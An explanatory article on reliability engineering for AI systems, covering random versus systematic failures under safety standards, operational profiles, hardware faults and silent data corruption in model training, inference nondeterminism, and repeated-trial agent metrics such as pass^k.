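# Random Failures in AI Systems and Unpredictable Human Behaviour

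## What counts as a random failure, and where unexpected human acts fit

A random failure is a breakdown that happens by chance, at a time nobody can predict. The owner of a large building cannot tell which lamp will burn out next, but can use records of many lamps to estimate roughly how many will burn out in a year. Other breakdowns do not happen by chance in this way, and reliability engineers call them systematic failures. For example, a calculator with a wrong rounding rule gives the same wrong answer each time someone enters the same sum, until somebody corrects the rule. Under international safety standards, engineers quantify random failures and try to prevent systematic ones through careful design and checking.

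Artificial intelligence (AI) systems fit this scheme badly. An image classifier, a program that has learned from examples to sort pictures into categories, may misread the same photograph in the same way every time, which makes the failure systematic. But nobody knows when a user will next supply such a photograph, so for the operator the errors occur as irregularly as lamps burn out. Much of what a system encounters also depends on how people drive and dress, what they type, and whether they try to confuse it for fun. How far can designers anticipate what people will do, and how much of an open world can training and testing cover?

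### The standard definitions

The basic text is IEC 61508, a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for electronic systems that protect people, such as the automatic shutdown of a chemical plant. Carmakers use an adaptation of it, ISO 26262. *Typology of failure rates*, from Techniques de l'Ingénieur, paraphrases the definition of a failure as the end of a unit's ability to perform a required function. A fault is the cause of a failure. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from French aircraft, rail and car companies, explains that a fault, such as a design mistake, produces a wrong internal state, which leads to a failure once it reaches the service the user receives. A fault can therefore remain in a system for years without causing a failure if nothing activates it.

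IEC 61508 defines random hardware failures and systematic failures separately. *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, quotes its definition of a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from some form of degradation in the hardware. A systematic failure has a deterministic link to a particular cause. According to the *systematic failure* entry (2014) in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar can remove that cause. Repair alone does not help, because a technician who swaps the failed unit for an identical one puts the same fault back.

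Only random failures count toward a failure rate. One reason, given in a note to the definitions that engineers copied into the mailing-list thread *Systematic and random error in systems*, is that engineers can predict rates of random hardware failure with reasonable accuracy but cannot easily foresee the events that lead to a systematic failure. *Random versus Systematic Failures*, a paper from the safety consultancy exida, reports that the standards committee also assumed a change of design or procedure would permanently fix a systematic failure, so there was no need to include it in a forecast.

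To guard against systematic failures, the standards require reviews, tests and documentation, with stricter requirements for greater dangers. Stricter requirements are meant to leave fewer faults. All software failures are treated as systematic. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that existing safety standards therefore contain no numerical failure target for software.

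### The constant-rate model

Over the life of many components the failure rate traces a curve shaped like a bathtub. It starts high, while manufacturing defects show up, then falls to a flat stretch, and climbs again as parts wear out. The textbook chapter *Systematic Failures, Especially Software* reserves the term "random hardware failures" for the flat stretch, and there the mathematics is simple. Suppose that in each hour the same small fraction λ of the surviving units fails, whatever their age. The probability that a unit is still working after t hours is then

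R(t) = exp(−λt).

A component with a failure rate of λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour fails on average once per million hours. A year of continuous running is 8,760 hours, so the probability of surviving it is R = exp(−0.00876), or about 0.9913. An operator with 10,000 such components should expect about 87 to fail in the first year, but can't predict which ones. The mean time to failure is 1/λ, or a million hours (about 114 years). This figure should not be read as a lifespan, because the model holds only until wear sets in, which may be decades earlier.

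These failure rates also add up. If a device needs all fifty of its components to work, and each fails independently at a rate of one per million hours, the device fails at a rate of fifty per million hours. Engineers add rates this way to estimate the failure rate of a whole machine from its parts list, and to divide a target rate among the parts. For a critical function on a large airliner, such as flight control, Delseny and colleagues give the target as no more than one loss per billion hours.

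### Disputes over the division

Even in hardware, it is hard to separate random failures from systematic ones. *Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, a post by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, traces chip failures that usually count as random to design decisions. For example, a wider metal track or a thicker connection between layers would have prevented a break. Sensor noise also looks random, since one can calculate how often a distance camera with a typical error of 10 millimetres will give a reading outside its safety margin, but a camera with an error of 5 millimetres might have removed the problem. The engineer suggests that a random failure may only be one that nobody can reproduce, or one that is too expensive to fix, but does not settle on either definition. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, thought the IEC definition of a random failure incomplete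 because stray photons, for example, can flip a bit in a memory chip without degrading the chip.

The vagueness affects safety records. exida's consultants found that some companies class most of their field failures as systematic, which removes those failures from the count and makes the equipment look better than it is. In *All Systematic Failures are Random*, a webinar for the same consultancy, Stewart (2016) described a survey that asked respondents to sort real failures into the two classes, and warned that their answers would lead to unrealistically low failure rates and possibly dangerous designs. Stewart's rule is to count every real failure until new records show that a fix has worked. Kenexis, another consultancy, gives the opposite advice on its *Functional Safety Podcast*, which calls applying failure-probability arithmetic to systematic failures "a fool's errand" and says good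 management procedures are the proper defence. Stewart has the better case for equipment already in service, because a protective valve that doesn't close protects no one, whatever the cause. The Kenexis warning is more persuasive before a system enters service, when there are no records to count.

The disagreement is sharper over machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from data. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, agrees with the standards that software failures are systematic even when they look erratic, as when two threads of a program happen to access the same variable at the same moment. Khlaaf argues that methods made for random hardware failures, such as listing the ways each part can break and estimating the mean time between breakdowns, suit learned models even less than ordinary software, because they examine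 individual parts while the harm comes from the design and behaviour of the whole system. Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*, conclude that every fault in a medical machine-learning system would count as systematic under IEC 61508. They add that neither this standard nor the other functional safety standards explicitly address machine learning.

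Braband, of the railway manufacturer Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, disagree in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They regard a learned model as a statistical fit, like a straight line drawn through scattered points but far more complicated. Such a fit has some probability of error even if everyone involved did their work properly, so they argue that safety assessors should assign it part of the system's allowance for dangerous random failures. Delseny and colleagues go further, arguing that because models of this kind are "stochastic by nature", today's software standards do not apply to them and the industry needs new ones.

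Braband and Schäbe illustrate their view with a device that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by comparing a single measurement with a fixed cut-off. If left objects average 0 and right objects average 6, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the cut-off is 3, about 1.35 in every thousand left objects will measure above 3 and go to the wrong side. The chance lies in which objects arrive, because the rule itself is fixed and sends an object that measures 3.2 to the right every time.

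Delseny and colleagues attribute randomness partly to training, where a slightly different sample of data would have produced a slightly different model. That matters for judging a training method, but their white paper covers only models that finish learning before they enter service and do not change afterwards. In *Failure Modes in ML*, Ladkin (2019) questioned determinism on different grounds. A neural network performs trillions of calculations, and he doubted that anyone could determine the effect of the rounding errors. His argument concerns what engineers can work out in advance, because the same operations in the same order still produce the same rounding errors.

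*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, which predates the debate over learned models, calls the contrast between random and systematic failures "very misleading" and holds that a probabilistic approach to software is inevitable. A program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail in them, but nobody can say when those circumstances will recur, and that uncertainty is enough to justify a probability. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences* applies similar thinking to components built from data. Systematic faults add to the overall failure rate even if nobody quantifies them, so such a component should have a numerical target derived from the target for the whole safety function.

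### Three sources of apparent randomness in AI

An AI system can behave unpredictably because of its hardware, because of chance its designers built into the model, or because of the inputs it receives.

Hardware faults are the classical example of random failures. A particle strike can flip a bit, and aging or a manufacturing defect can make a chip miscalculate occasionally.

Chance inside the model is common in language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models produce text piece by piece, usually drawing each piece at random from a list of weighted candidates. The same model on the same chip can therefore answer a question correctly one day and incorrectly the next, and an AI agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Nothing has worn out, so the IEC's definition of a random failure does not apply, but failures on a given question still have a well-defined rate.

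Of the sources of random failure, the arrival of inputs involves people most. In these cases, the model consistently fails on certain inputs, and the only uncertainty is when someone will supply one.

Repeating a run helps to tell these cases apart. If an engineer reruns the same input with the same random draws, an error caused by a temporary hardware fault will most likely disappear, but one caused by the input will recur. If the engineer lets the draws vary, the share of wrong answers estimates how often the model's randomness leads to a wrong answer on that input.

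### How people's behaviour sets the failure rate

For inputs on which a model reliably fails, the failure rate follows from a short formula. It needs two ingredients. One is the failure region F, the set of all inputs on which the model fails. The other is the operational profile, written Op(x): the probability that x is the next input in actual use. The probability of failure per use is then

p = Σ Op(x), summed over every input x in F.

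Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, give the formula as an integral because they treat images as points in a continuous space. They call reliability a "user-centred" property because it depends on what users do. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes p as the share of inputs that would fail in an endless series of independent draws from the profile. If a model samples its answers, each term Op(x) must be multiplied by the probability of failure on that input. At n uses per hour, there are about n × p failures per hour, so the constant-rate model applies again as long as the profile doesn't change.

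A system's error rate may soon change. Petersen and colleagues list the documented case of a system for recognising melanoma, a skin cancer, whose judgements shifted when a surgeon had drawn on the patient's skin. Marking a lesion before an operation is ordinary medical practice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a system misclassifies 5 per cent of photographs of unmarked skin and 55 per cent of photographs with pen marks. If doctors mark 2 per cent of the lesions they photograph, the overall error rate is 6 per cent. If the hospital then changes its routine and they mark half, the rate rises to 30 per cent.

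| Photographs | Share misclassified | Share of use before | Share of use after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked skin | 5% | 98% | 50% |
| Marked skin | 55% | 2% | 50% |
| **All photographs** | | **6% misclassified** | **30% misclassified** |

The error rate has risen fivefold, though nobody has changed the model. The only people who may have made a mistake in the ordinary sense are those who left pen marks out of the training data.

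The example also shows a weakness in the formula. Estimating p from test results usually means assuming that successive inputs are independent, but inputs from people are not. A surgeon who marks one lesion will probably mark the next five, so errors cluster, and a monthly average does not show the mornings when many occur.

Safety engineers who use the formula also have to estimate the profile. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, uses automatic emergency braking in cars as its example. It starts from an aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour and divides this among the conditions that might cause the braking system to fail, weighting each condition's failure probability by how often cars are likely to meet it. These weights depend on estimates of road conditions and of how people on the road behave. If a condition turns out to be ten times as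 common as estimated, it contributes ten times as much to the total. Zhao and colleagues include this uncertainty in their formula for the variance of p, where uncertainty about how common a kind of input is counts in proportion to the square of the model's failure probability on that kind of input. Not knowing people's habits therefore matters most where the model is likely to fail.

### Operational design domain, out-of-distribution inputs and coverage

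Designers can limit the problem by stating the conditions in which a system is meant to work. For a self-driving car, this statement is called the operational design domain and lists conditions such as places, speeds, weather and road types. Khlaaf proposes doing the same for AI in general, and argues that otherwise nobody can properly assess the safety of general-purpose models, because they have too many possible uses, and therefore too many risks, to examine.

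An out-of-distribution input is unlike those on which the developers trained or tested the system, but it can still fall well inside the stated domain. If the melanoma system is for photographs of skin lesions taken in a clinic, a marked lesion is within its domain, though the training pictures may not have included any. A patient's snapshot taken at home is outside the domain, even if it closely resembles a training picture. Neither property determines whether the model fails, because it may classify an unfamiliar input correctly or a familiar one incorrectly.

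Coverage is the share of situations met in use that were represented in training or testing, weighted by how often each situation occurs. If the developers' data included every kind of unmarked skin but no marked skin, their coverage fell from 98 per cent to 50 per cent when the hospital changed its routine, even though the data set stayed the same. Like the failure rate, coverage depends on how users behave.

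It also limits what a test can prove. If a test has coverage C, the failure probability is at most the part measured on represented situations plus 1 − C, because the model could fail in every other situation. With coverage of 99.9 per cent, those other situations could produce as many as one failure per thousand uses. Claiming fewer than one failure per million uses requires coverage above 99.9999 per cent, or a separate reason to believe that the model handles situations the test did not represent.

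Measuring C is difficult because it requires the probability of situations that no one has recorded. Zhao and colleagues faced this problem even in a deliberately simple exercise, where each input was two numbers between 0 and 1. They divided the square of possible inputs into 250 × 250 cells (62,500) and estimated the operational profile and the failure probability for each. Where a cell held no data, they decided the right answer by a vote among the model's own predictions, assuming that the model does better than random guessing. This is a reasonable stopgap for an exercise, but it means the model is tested against its own predictions exactly where evidence is missing. The number of cells also grows quickly with the size of the input. Ten numbers per input would require about 10²⁴ equally fine cells, and a photograph contains many thousands of numbers.

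### Where human acts belong

Published definitions differ on whether human error counts as a random or a systematic failure. The technical report ISO/TR 12489, whose definition IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* reproduces for the drilling industry, includes inattention, stress and tiredness among the mechanisms behind random failures. Petersen and colleagues, working from IEC 61508, list operator mistakes among the causes of systematic faults. The two can be reconciled by separating occasional slips from errors that the procedure itself causes. A trained operator who occasionally presses the wrong button out of fatigue behaves much like a component with a failure rate. If the instructions lead every operator to press the wrong button, the fault is in the procedure and can be fixed by rewriting the instructions.

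The surgeon with the pen and a pedestrian who crosses a road away from the crossing fit neither description, because they are not part of the system and may be doing nothing wrong. Their act is a triggering condition, the term used in the car-safety standard ISO 21448 for a circumstance that sets off a failure already latent in the system. The failure is systematic, even though the timing of the act is uncertain. An unexpected human act therefore belongs in the operational profile, where designers can in principle estimate how common it is and check whether it reaches the failure region.

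Failure-rate estimates stop working when someone deliberately searches for inputs that cause failures. A user who tries hundreds of phrasings until a chatbot breaks its rules is not drawing inputs from a stable profile, and later users can start from the phrasing that worked. Failure rates from ordinary use therefore reveal little about how often determined attackers will succeed. Ladkin makes a similar point about computer security, where he sees no well-defined probability that anyone could hope to measure.

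### The charge that "random" excuses too much

Putting a probability on errors can give developers an excuse for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits a 1996 argument by Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, that when programmers call their mistakes "bugs", as if they were natural and inevitable, it becomes hard to hold anyone responsible for the damage. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible because some misclassification really is unavoidable. The paper describes a hypothetical skin-cancer detector with a promised accuracy of 94 per cent. As long as it performs as promised, its developers can say they expected every error. If accuracy then drops substantially, they can blame a bug without mentioning negligence or a change in the patients and photographs the system receives.

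This is a fair criticism of how people use the word, and the pen marks illustrate it. Of every thousand patients in the hospital's first period, 60 get a wrong result, which matches the promised 94 per cent. But 11 of the 60 come from the 20 patients with marked skin. "Six per cent random error" would falsely describe their results, since more than half of that group got a wrong result for a cause that someone could have found and removed. What counts as unavoidable also changes over time, according to the same paper, because an error that used to pass for bad luck can become evidence of careless work once better debugging tools exist.

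A failure rate need not serve as an excuse if the developer also publishes the operational design domain, the assumed profile and the error rate for each kind of input, because others can then check the claim. When accuracy falls from 94 to 70 per cent, the hospital can look up whether the developer tested marked skin and whether anyone told the developer about the new routine.

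## Hardware faults in the chips that run AI models

Computer chips, like lamps, can fail by chance in the strict sense. An AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights. To produce an answer, the chip multiplies these weights by numbers that represent the user's input, then uses the results in further multiplications. The chip stores each number as a row of bits, and a physical fault can turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. If the fault changes a stored weight, every later calculation that uses that weight gets the wrong value until somebody reloads the model. If it occurs during a multiplication, only that result is wrong at first, but later calculations may use it.

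Some faults are momentary, such as a bit flip caused by a cosmic ray. Others come from a defective core, one of a chip's many processing units, which may work properly for a long time and then make errors only when the chip is hot or busy.

### Why it matters which bit flips

Many models store numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. One bit gives the sign, eight bits give an exponent E, which sets the number's scale, and seven bits give a mantissa M, which supplies the finer detail. The number's absolute value is 2^(E − 127) × (1 + M/128). For 0.5, M is 0 and E is 126, or 01111110 in binary.

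| Bit that flips | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.50390625 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit (0 to 1) | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit (1 to 0) | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit (0 to 1) | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that flipping exponent bit j (numbered from 0 to 7) from 0 to 1 multiplies a value by 2^(2^j), and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the value by the same factor. Shrinking a number almost to zero usually does little harm because it removes one contribution among thousands, whereas a number of 10³⁸ outweighs all the others. Gradients, the numbers that determine how training adjusts each weight, are mostly small, so their upper exponent bits contain many zeros and a flip tends to enlarge them. *TrainSDC* therefore scales the gradients up during the calculation, so that more of these bits are 1 and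 a flip tends to shrink the number instead.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) trained a small language model for 1,000 steps and flipped a chosen bit in some of the multiplications in about one step out of ten. They tested each bit position, and only exponent bits had a measurable effect. Flipping some of these raised the model's error, and flipping the higher ones produced "not a number", the code for an undefined result. They injected faults far more often than real chips produce them, so the experiment doesn't show how often training goes wrong in practice. Real faults can also flip several bits at once. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a simulation of faults in a chip's circuits, most bit-flip errors involved more than one bit.

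### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption is harder to notice than a crash because the hardware returns a wrong result without any error signal, and the program continues to use it. *Robust AI*, a textbook chapter, describes a fault at Facebook that occasionally caused the size of a valid file to be reported as zero. The software then failed to decompress the file, and the file's contents were missing from the output database.

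Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained fifteen servers that a cloud provider had taken out of service for silent errors. They trained identical models on each of these servers and on a healthy one. Both machines carried out the same instructions in the same order, so any difference had to come from the hardware. The errors came in bursts. One server's results matched the healthy server's for about 450 steps and then began to diverge. Errors within a single step never changed the gradients by more than about 5 per cent of their size, but over many steps the weights moved steadily apart, while the training loss (the usual measure of a model's error) stayed nearly identical.

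Most of the models were still usable. When Ma and colleagues trained an existing model further on question-answering tasks, training on faulty servers generally changed its answers no more than shuffling the training data did. On one faulty server, however, the loss jumped near the end of training, and the finished model scored zero on a test where the model trained on the healthy server scored 91 per cent.

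An obvious error may do less lasting harm than a hidden one. Xia and colleagues injected faults into different parts of two small models. Most faults in the forward calculation, which produces the model's output, made the loss jump visibly, but later training smoothed out the jump. Faults in the calculations that set how strongly each word influences the others barely changed the loss at first, yet left the largest deviation at the end. Engineers who monitor only the loss can miss some of the worst errors.

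### How often hardware interrupts training

The best public figures on these faults come from companies that train large models, because thousands of chips work in step and one failure can stop them all. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a report from Meta, covers 54 days of training on about 16,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of this work. The job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours. Meta attributed roughly 78 per cent of these interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, including 148 to faulty GPUs, 72 to the GPUs' main memory and only six to silent data corruption.

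This is a low rate per chip, about one interruption every five and a half years. If the rates add up across chips, a job on 100,000 of them would stop every half hour. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives the same estimate. *MCCL* (2026) reaches a similar figure from network links alone, assuming that each link lasts five years on average.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper from Meta, lists 678 interruptions to a job on about 32,000 GPUs, again 78 per cent of them from hardware. It reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server held the usual eight GPUs, the job had about nine interruptions a day, and the list would cover about ten weeks of training. On the same assumption, the Llama 3 job had 3.9 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, so the hardware or its upkeep had improved. But 37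 of the newer interruptions, or 5.5 per cent, involved silent corruption or other numerical errors, which often took engineers hours or days to trace. The Llama 3 figure was 1.4 per cent, but for a narrower category, so the rise may partly reflect a change in labelling.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google's engineers repeated about 0.25 per cent of training steps because they suspected silent corruption, and that 6 per cent of those repeats confirmed a real hardware error. That is about 15 corrupted steps in every 100,000, not counting any that went unnoticed.

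Treating every chip as having the same constant failure rate is only a rough approximation. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 numerical interruptions to seven servers. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) found that machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) reports that the failure rate in a cluster of 16,000 older GPUs varied sevenfold over time. Failure rates for larger clusters are also uncertain. The rate in Meta's 32,000-GPU job implies a failure every 50 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, but Salpekar and colleagues put the figure at every 18 minutes.

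A stopped job does not always mean a broken chip. *Leto* (2026) reports that across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, operators resolved 22.7 per cent of failures by restarting on the same hardware.

### Remedies

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits alongside the data. The most common kind can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that it can miss three or more flips and does not protect against errors in the calculation itself.

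Engineers can catch those errors by running the calculation twice and comparing the results. A passing fault is unlikely to cause the same error both times, but a permanently defective core might, so the second run should take place on another chip. Ma and colleagues tried a method that needs less computation, using checksums to test whether the totals of a calculation agree, but it did not detect the errors reliably. They suggest adding a spare group of chips that repeats the work of a different group at each step. Xia and colleagues recalculate only the part of the model where errors are hardest to see, and monitor the rest. This added between 1.65 and 6.76 per cent to the running time in their tests.

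Checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, limit how much work a failure destroys. At 100,000 GPUs, Meta would have a failure every 18 minutes and each restart would take up to ten minutes, so the chips would spend only 44 per cent of their time on useful training. Salpekar and colleagues raised this to 80 per cent by dividing the chips into groups, so that when one group restarts, the others keep training. Checkpoints help less against silent corruption, because the saved copy may already contain the error.

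Screening removes bad machines before they do damage. Meta runs a fixed training job on its servers and looks for servers whose results differ. The developers of BlueLM, a language model trained on thousands of GPUs, cut their daily hardware failure rate from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent by addressing recurring faults, and exclude machines with a history of failure. Screening cannot find every defect, though. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) warns that heavy training workloads can expose defects that a chip's factory tests would probably miss.

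### When copies fail together

Redundancy works very well against independent faults. Suppose three chips do the same calculation, each gives a wrong result with probability p, and the system accepts the majority result. The system can then go wrong only if at least two chips do, which has probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If p is one in a thousand, this comes to about three in a million, so errors become more than 300 times rarer. Chips can also fail together from a shared cause, such as an overheated cabinet, which is called a common-cause failure. If a tenth of each chip's errors come from a cause that affects all three at once, the majority will be wrong about once in ten thousand calculations, over thirty times as often as if all errors were independent.

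Ma and colleagues confirmed that their healthy servers all gave identical results for the same calculation, so a difference reveals faulty hardware. But copies of a model share nearly all the causes of the model's own mistakes. If a skin-cancer model misreads a lesion because of a surgeon's pen marks, every healthy copy will misread it too, and a vote among them will be unanimous. Sampling the copies' answers produces some disagreement, but a majority vote will not correct an error that most samples contain.

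A natural response is to use different programs instead of copies. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

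Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared errors came from the same misunderstanding. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The programmers had not copied from each other, and programs from the two universities failed on the same inputs. Some parts of the problem were probably harder, so different people made mistakes in the same places.

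Majority voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. The published counts imply that in a randomly chosen group of three, at least two programs failed together on about 37 inputs, compared with about one if failures were independent. A majority vote would therefore have made failures roughly 19 times rarer, rather than the more than 600 times expected under independence. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one fairly small problem and did not make the method useless. But anyone who needs extreme reliability cannot assume independence, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at that level either.

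Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes that language models can write many versions of a program cheaply, which makes the question practical again. Versions written by the same model may well share more misconceptions than those written by 27 students, since they all come from the same training.

### Failures that only looked random

In August 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, began to complain of poor answers, while others noticed nothing wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says the problem "looked like random, inconsistent degradation", but the company traced it to three errors in its software and settings.

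The first error began on 5 August and at first sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. The system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so some people got several bad answers in a row while others had no problems.

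The second was a faulty setting on servers that use Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to words that did not belong, so Thai characters might appear in an English answer.

The third bug was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip. The system chose each word from the most probable candidates, and a shortcut for finding them sometimes returned completely wrong ones. This happened only with certain model configurations and certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until August, when Anthropic removed the workaround. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

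Rerunning a prompt normally helps to separate a passing hardware fault from a software error, but here it could have made a software error look like a hardware fault. The output could depend on batch size as well as the prompt. Batch size usually depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so strangers' requests may have affected whether a user got a good answer. Replacing chips would not have helped, and neither would a vote among servers with the same bug. Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the faulty changes and switched to an exact method of finding the most probable words.

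Anthropic's tests had missed these errors partly because the test results were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the errors occurred. Anthropic has since promised more sensitive tests that run continuously on the live service, and it has asked users to keep reporting bad answers.

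## The same AI agent given the same task many times

An AI agent, a language model that can take actions such as changing a booking, can get different results when it repeats the same task. It makes hundreds of random word choices during one task, and its answers can also change with batch size, the number of requests the server processes together, even when the server is working correctly. An average success rate doesn't show this variation. An agent with a success rate of 80 per cent might always fail the same fifth of its tasks, in which case its owner could give those tasks to a person, or it might fail any task one time in five, without warning.

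### Why the answers vary

At each step, a language model gives every candidate for the next piece of text a score. The software then converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T), summed over every candidate j.

Here z_i is the score of candidate i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. Suppose there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1. The model picks the higher-scoring one 73 per cent of the time at T = 1 and 88 per cent of the time at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the software skips the random draw and takes the candidate with the highest score.

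One different word can change the course of a task, because the model bases what it writes next on what it has already written. If a run contains 1,000 pieces of text, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of differing from the usual choice, about 63 per cent of runs will contain at least one difference.

With the temperature at zero, the same prompt should always produce the same answer, but on commercial services it often doesn't. This happens because chips round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. The differences inside a language model are far smaller, but they can change which token the model picks when two have almost equal scores.

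Other customers' requests affect the order in which the chip adds numbers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the number of requests in a batch influences how the chip splits long sums into blocks. That number varies with the load on the server. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified this variation as the main cause of differing outputs. According to the company's post, which Willison (2025) quotes and finds convincing, a typical calculation contains no step where the unpredictable order in which processor cores finish would matter, although many engineers had blamed it.

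Engineers can remove the effect by making the calculations add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab published code for this, and LMSYS built on it in SGLang, its software for running language models. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that the fix cut the number of different outputs in 1,000 identical runs from 80 to one, with an overhead of about 34 per cent. Morph sells a model that makes repeatable edits to code, so it has a reason to stress the problem.

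The same prompt in the same batch should give the same answer, so batching does not cause random failures in the strict sense, but users cannot see or choose the batch.

### A test with a simulated customer

To measure how much agents vary, researchers need tasks they can repeat exactly and score unambiguously. τ-bench (Yao and colleagues, 2024) takes its tasks from customer service at an airline and an online shop. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. Each task has a customer with a history and preferences, an instruction stating what the customer wants, a database of bookings or orders, and a policy the agent must follow, for example on refunds. A second language model, called the user simulator, plays the customer. The agent can look up records, change them and write to the customer.

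At the end of the conversation, a program checks whether the database is in the correct state. For example, one customer wants a one-way economy flight from New York to Seattle on 20 May, leaving after 11 a.m., with three checked bags and no travel insurance. An agent that books the right flight with two bags fails, regardless of how well it handled the conversation.

This check is strict, but it ignores how the agent reached the result. If the agent never verifies the caller's identity and the caller happens to be the account holder, the final database is still correct. The answer key can also be wrong. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. A language model plays the customer, so some of the variation between runs comes from the customer rather than the agent.

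### Succeeding every time

τ-bench introduced a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and the attempts are independent, pass^k for that task is p^k. The score for the whole test is the average over its tasks. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, gives the probability of at least one success in k attempts. That suits a programmer who can throw away the failures, but an airline's customers each get one attempt.

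The three agents below all have an average success rate of 80 per cent.

| Agent | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | 80% | 64% | 41.0% | 16.8% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, and 60% of the time on the rest | 80% | 68% | 56.5% | 50.8% |
| Always succeeds on four fifths of the tasks, never on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

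The second agent's pass^8 is the average of 1 and 0.6⁸. Since 0.6⁸ is only 0.017, almost all of the score comes from the half of the tasks that the agent never fails. For a given average success rate, pass^k is lowest when the agent is equally likely to succeed at every task and highest when it always succeeds at some tasks and always fails the others.

Testers do not know p, so they run each task n times and count the successes, c. Their estimate of pass^k for the task is

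C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 runs, there are 45 ways to choose eight runs, and only one of them leaves out both failures. The estimate of pass^8 is therefore 1/45, or 2.2 per cent.

That figure may be far from the agent's true chance. If p is 0.8, the true pass^8 is 16.8 per cent, but ten runs can produce only four estimates: 100 per cent after ten successes, 20 per cent after nine, 2.2 per cent after eight and zero after fewer. Their probabilities are about 10.7, 26.8, 30.2 and 32.2 per cent respectively. The average of the estimates, weighted by these probabilities, equals the true value, so the formula is correct on average but very noisy for a single task.

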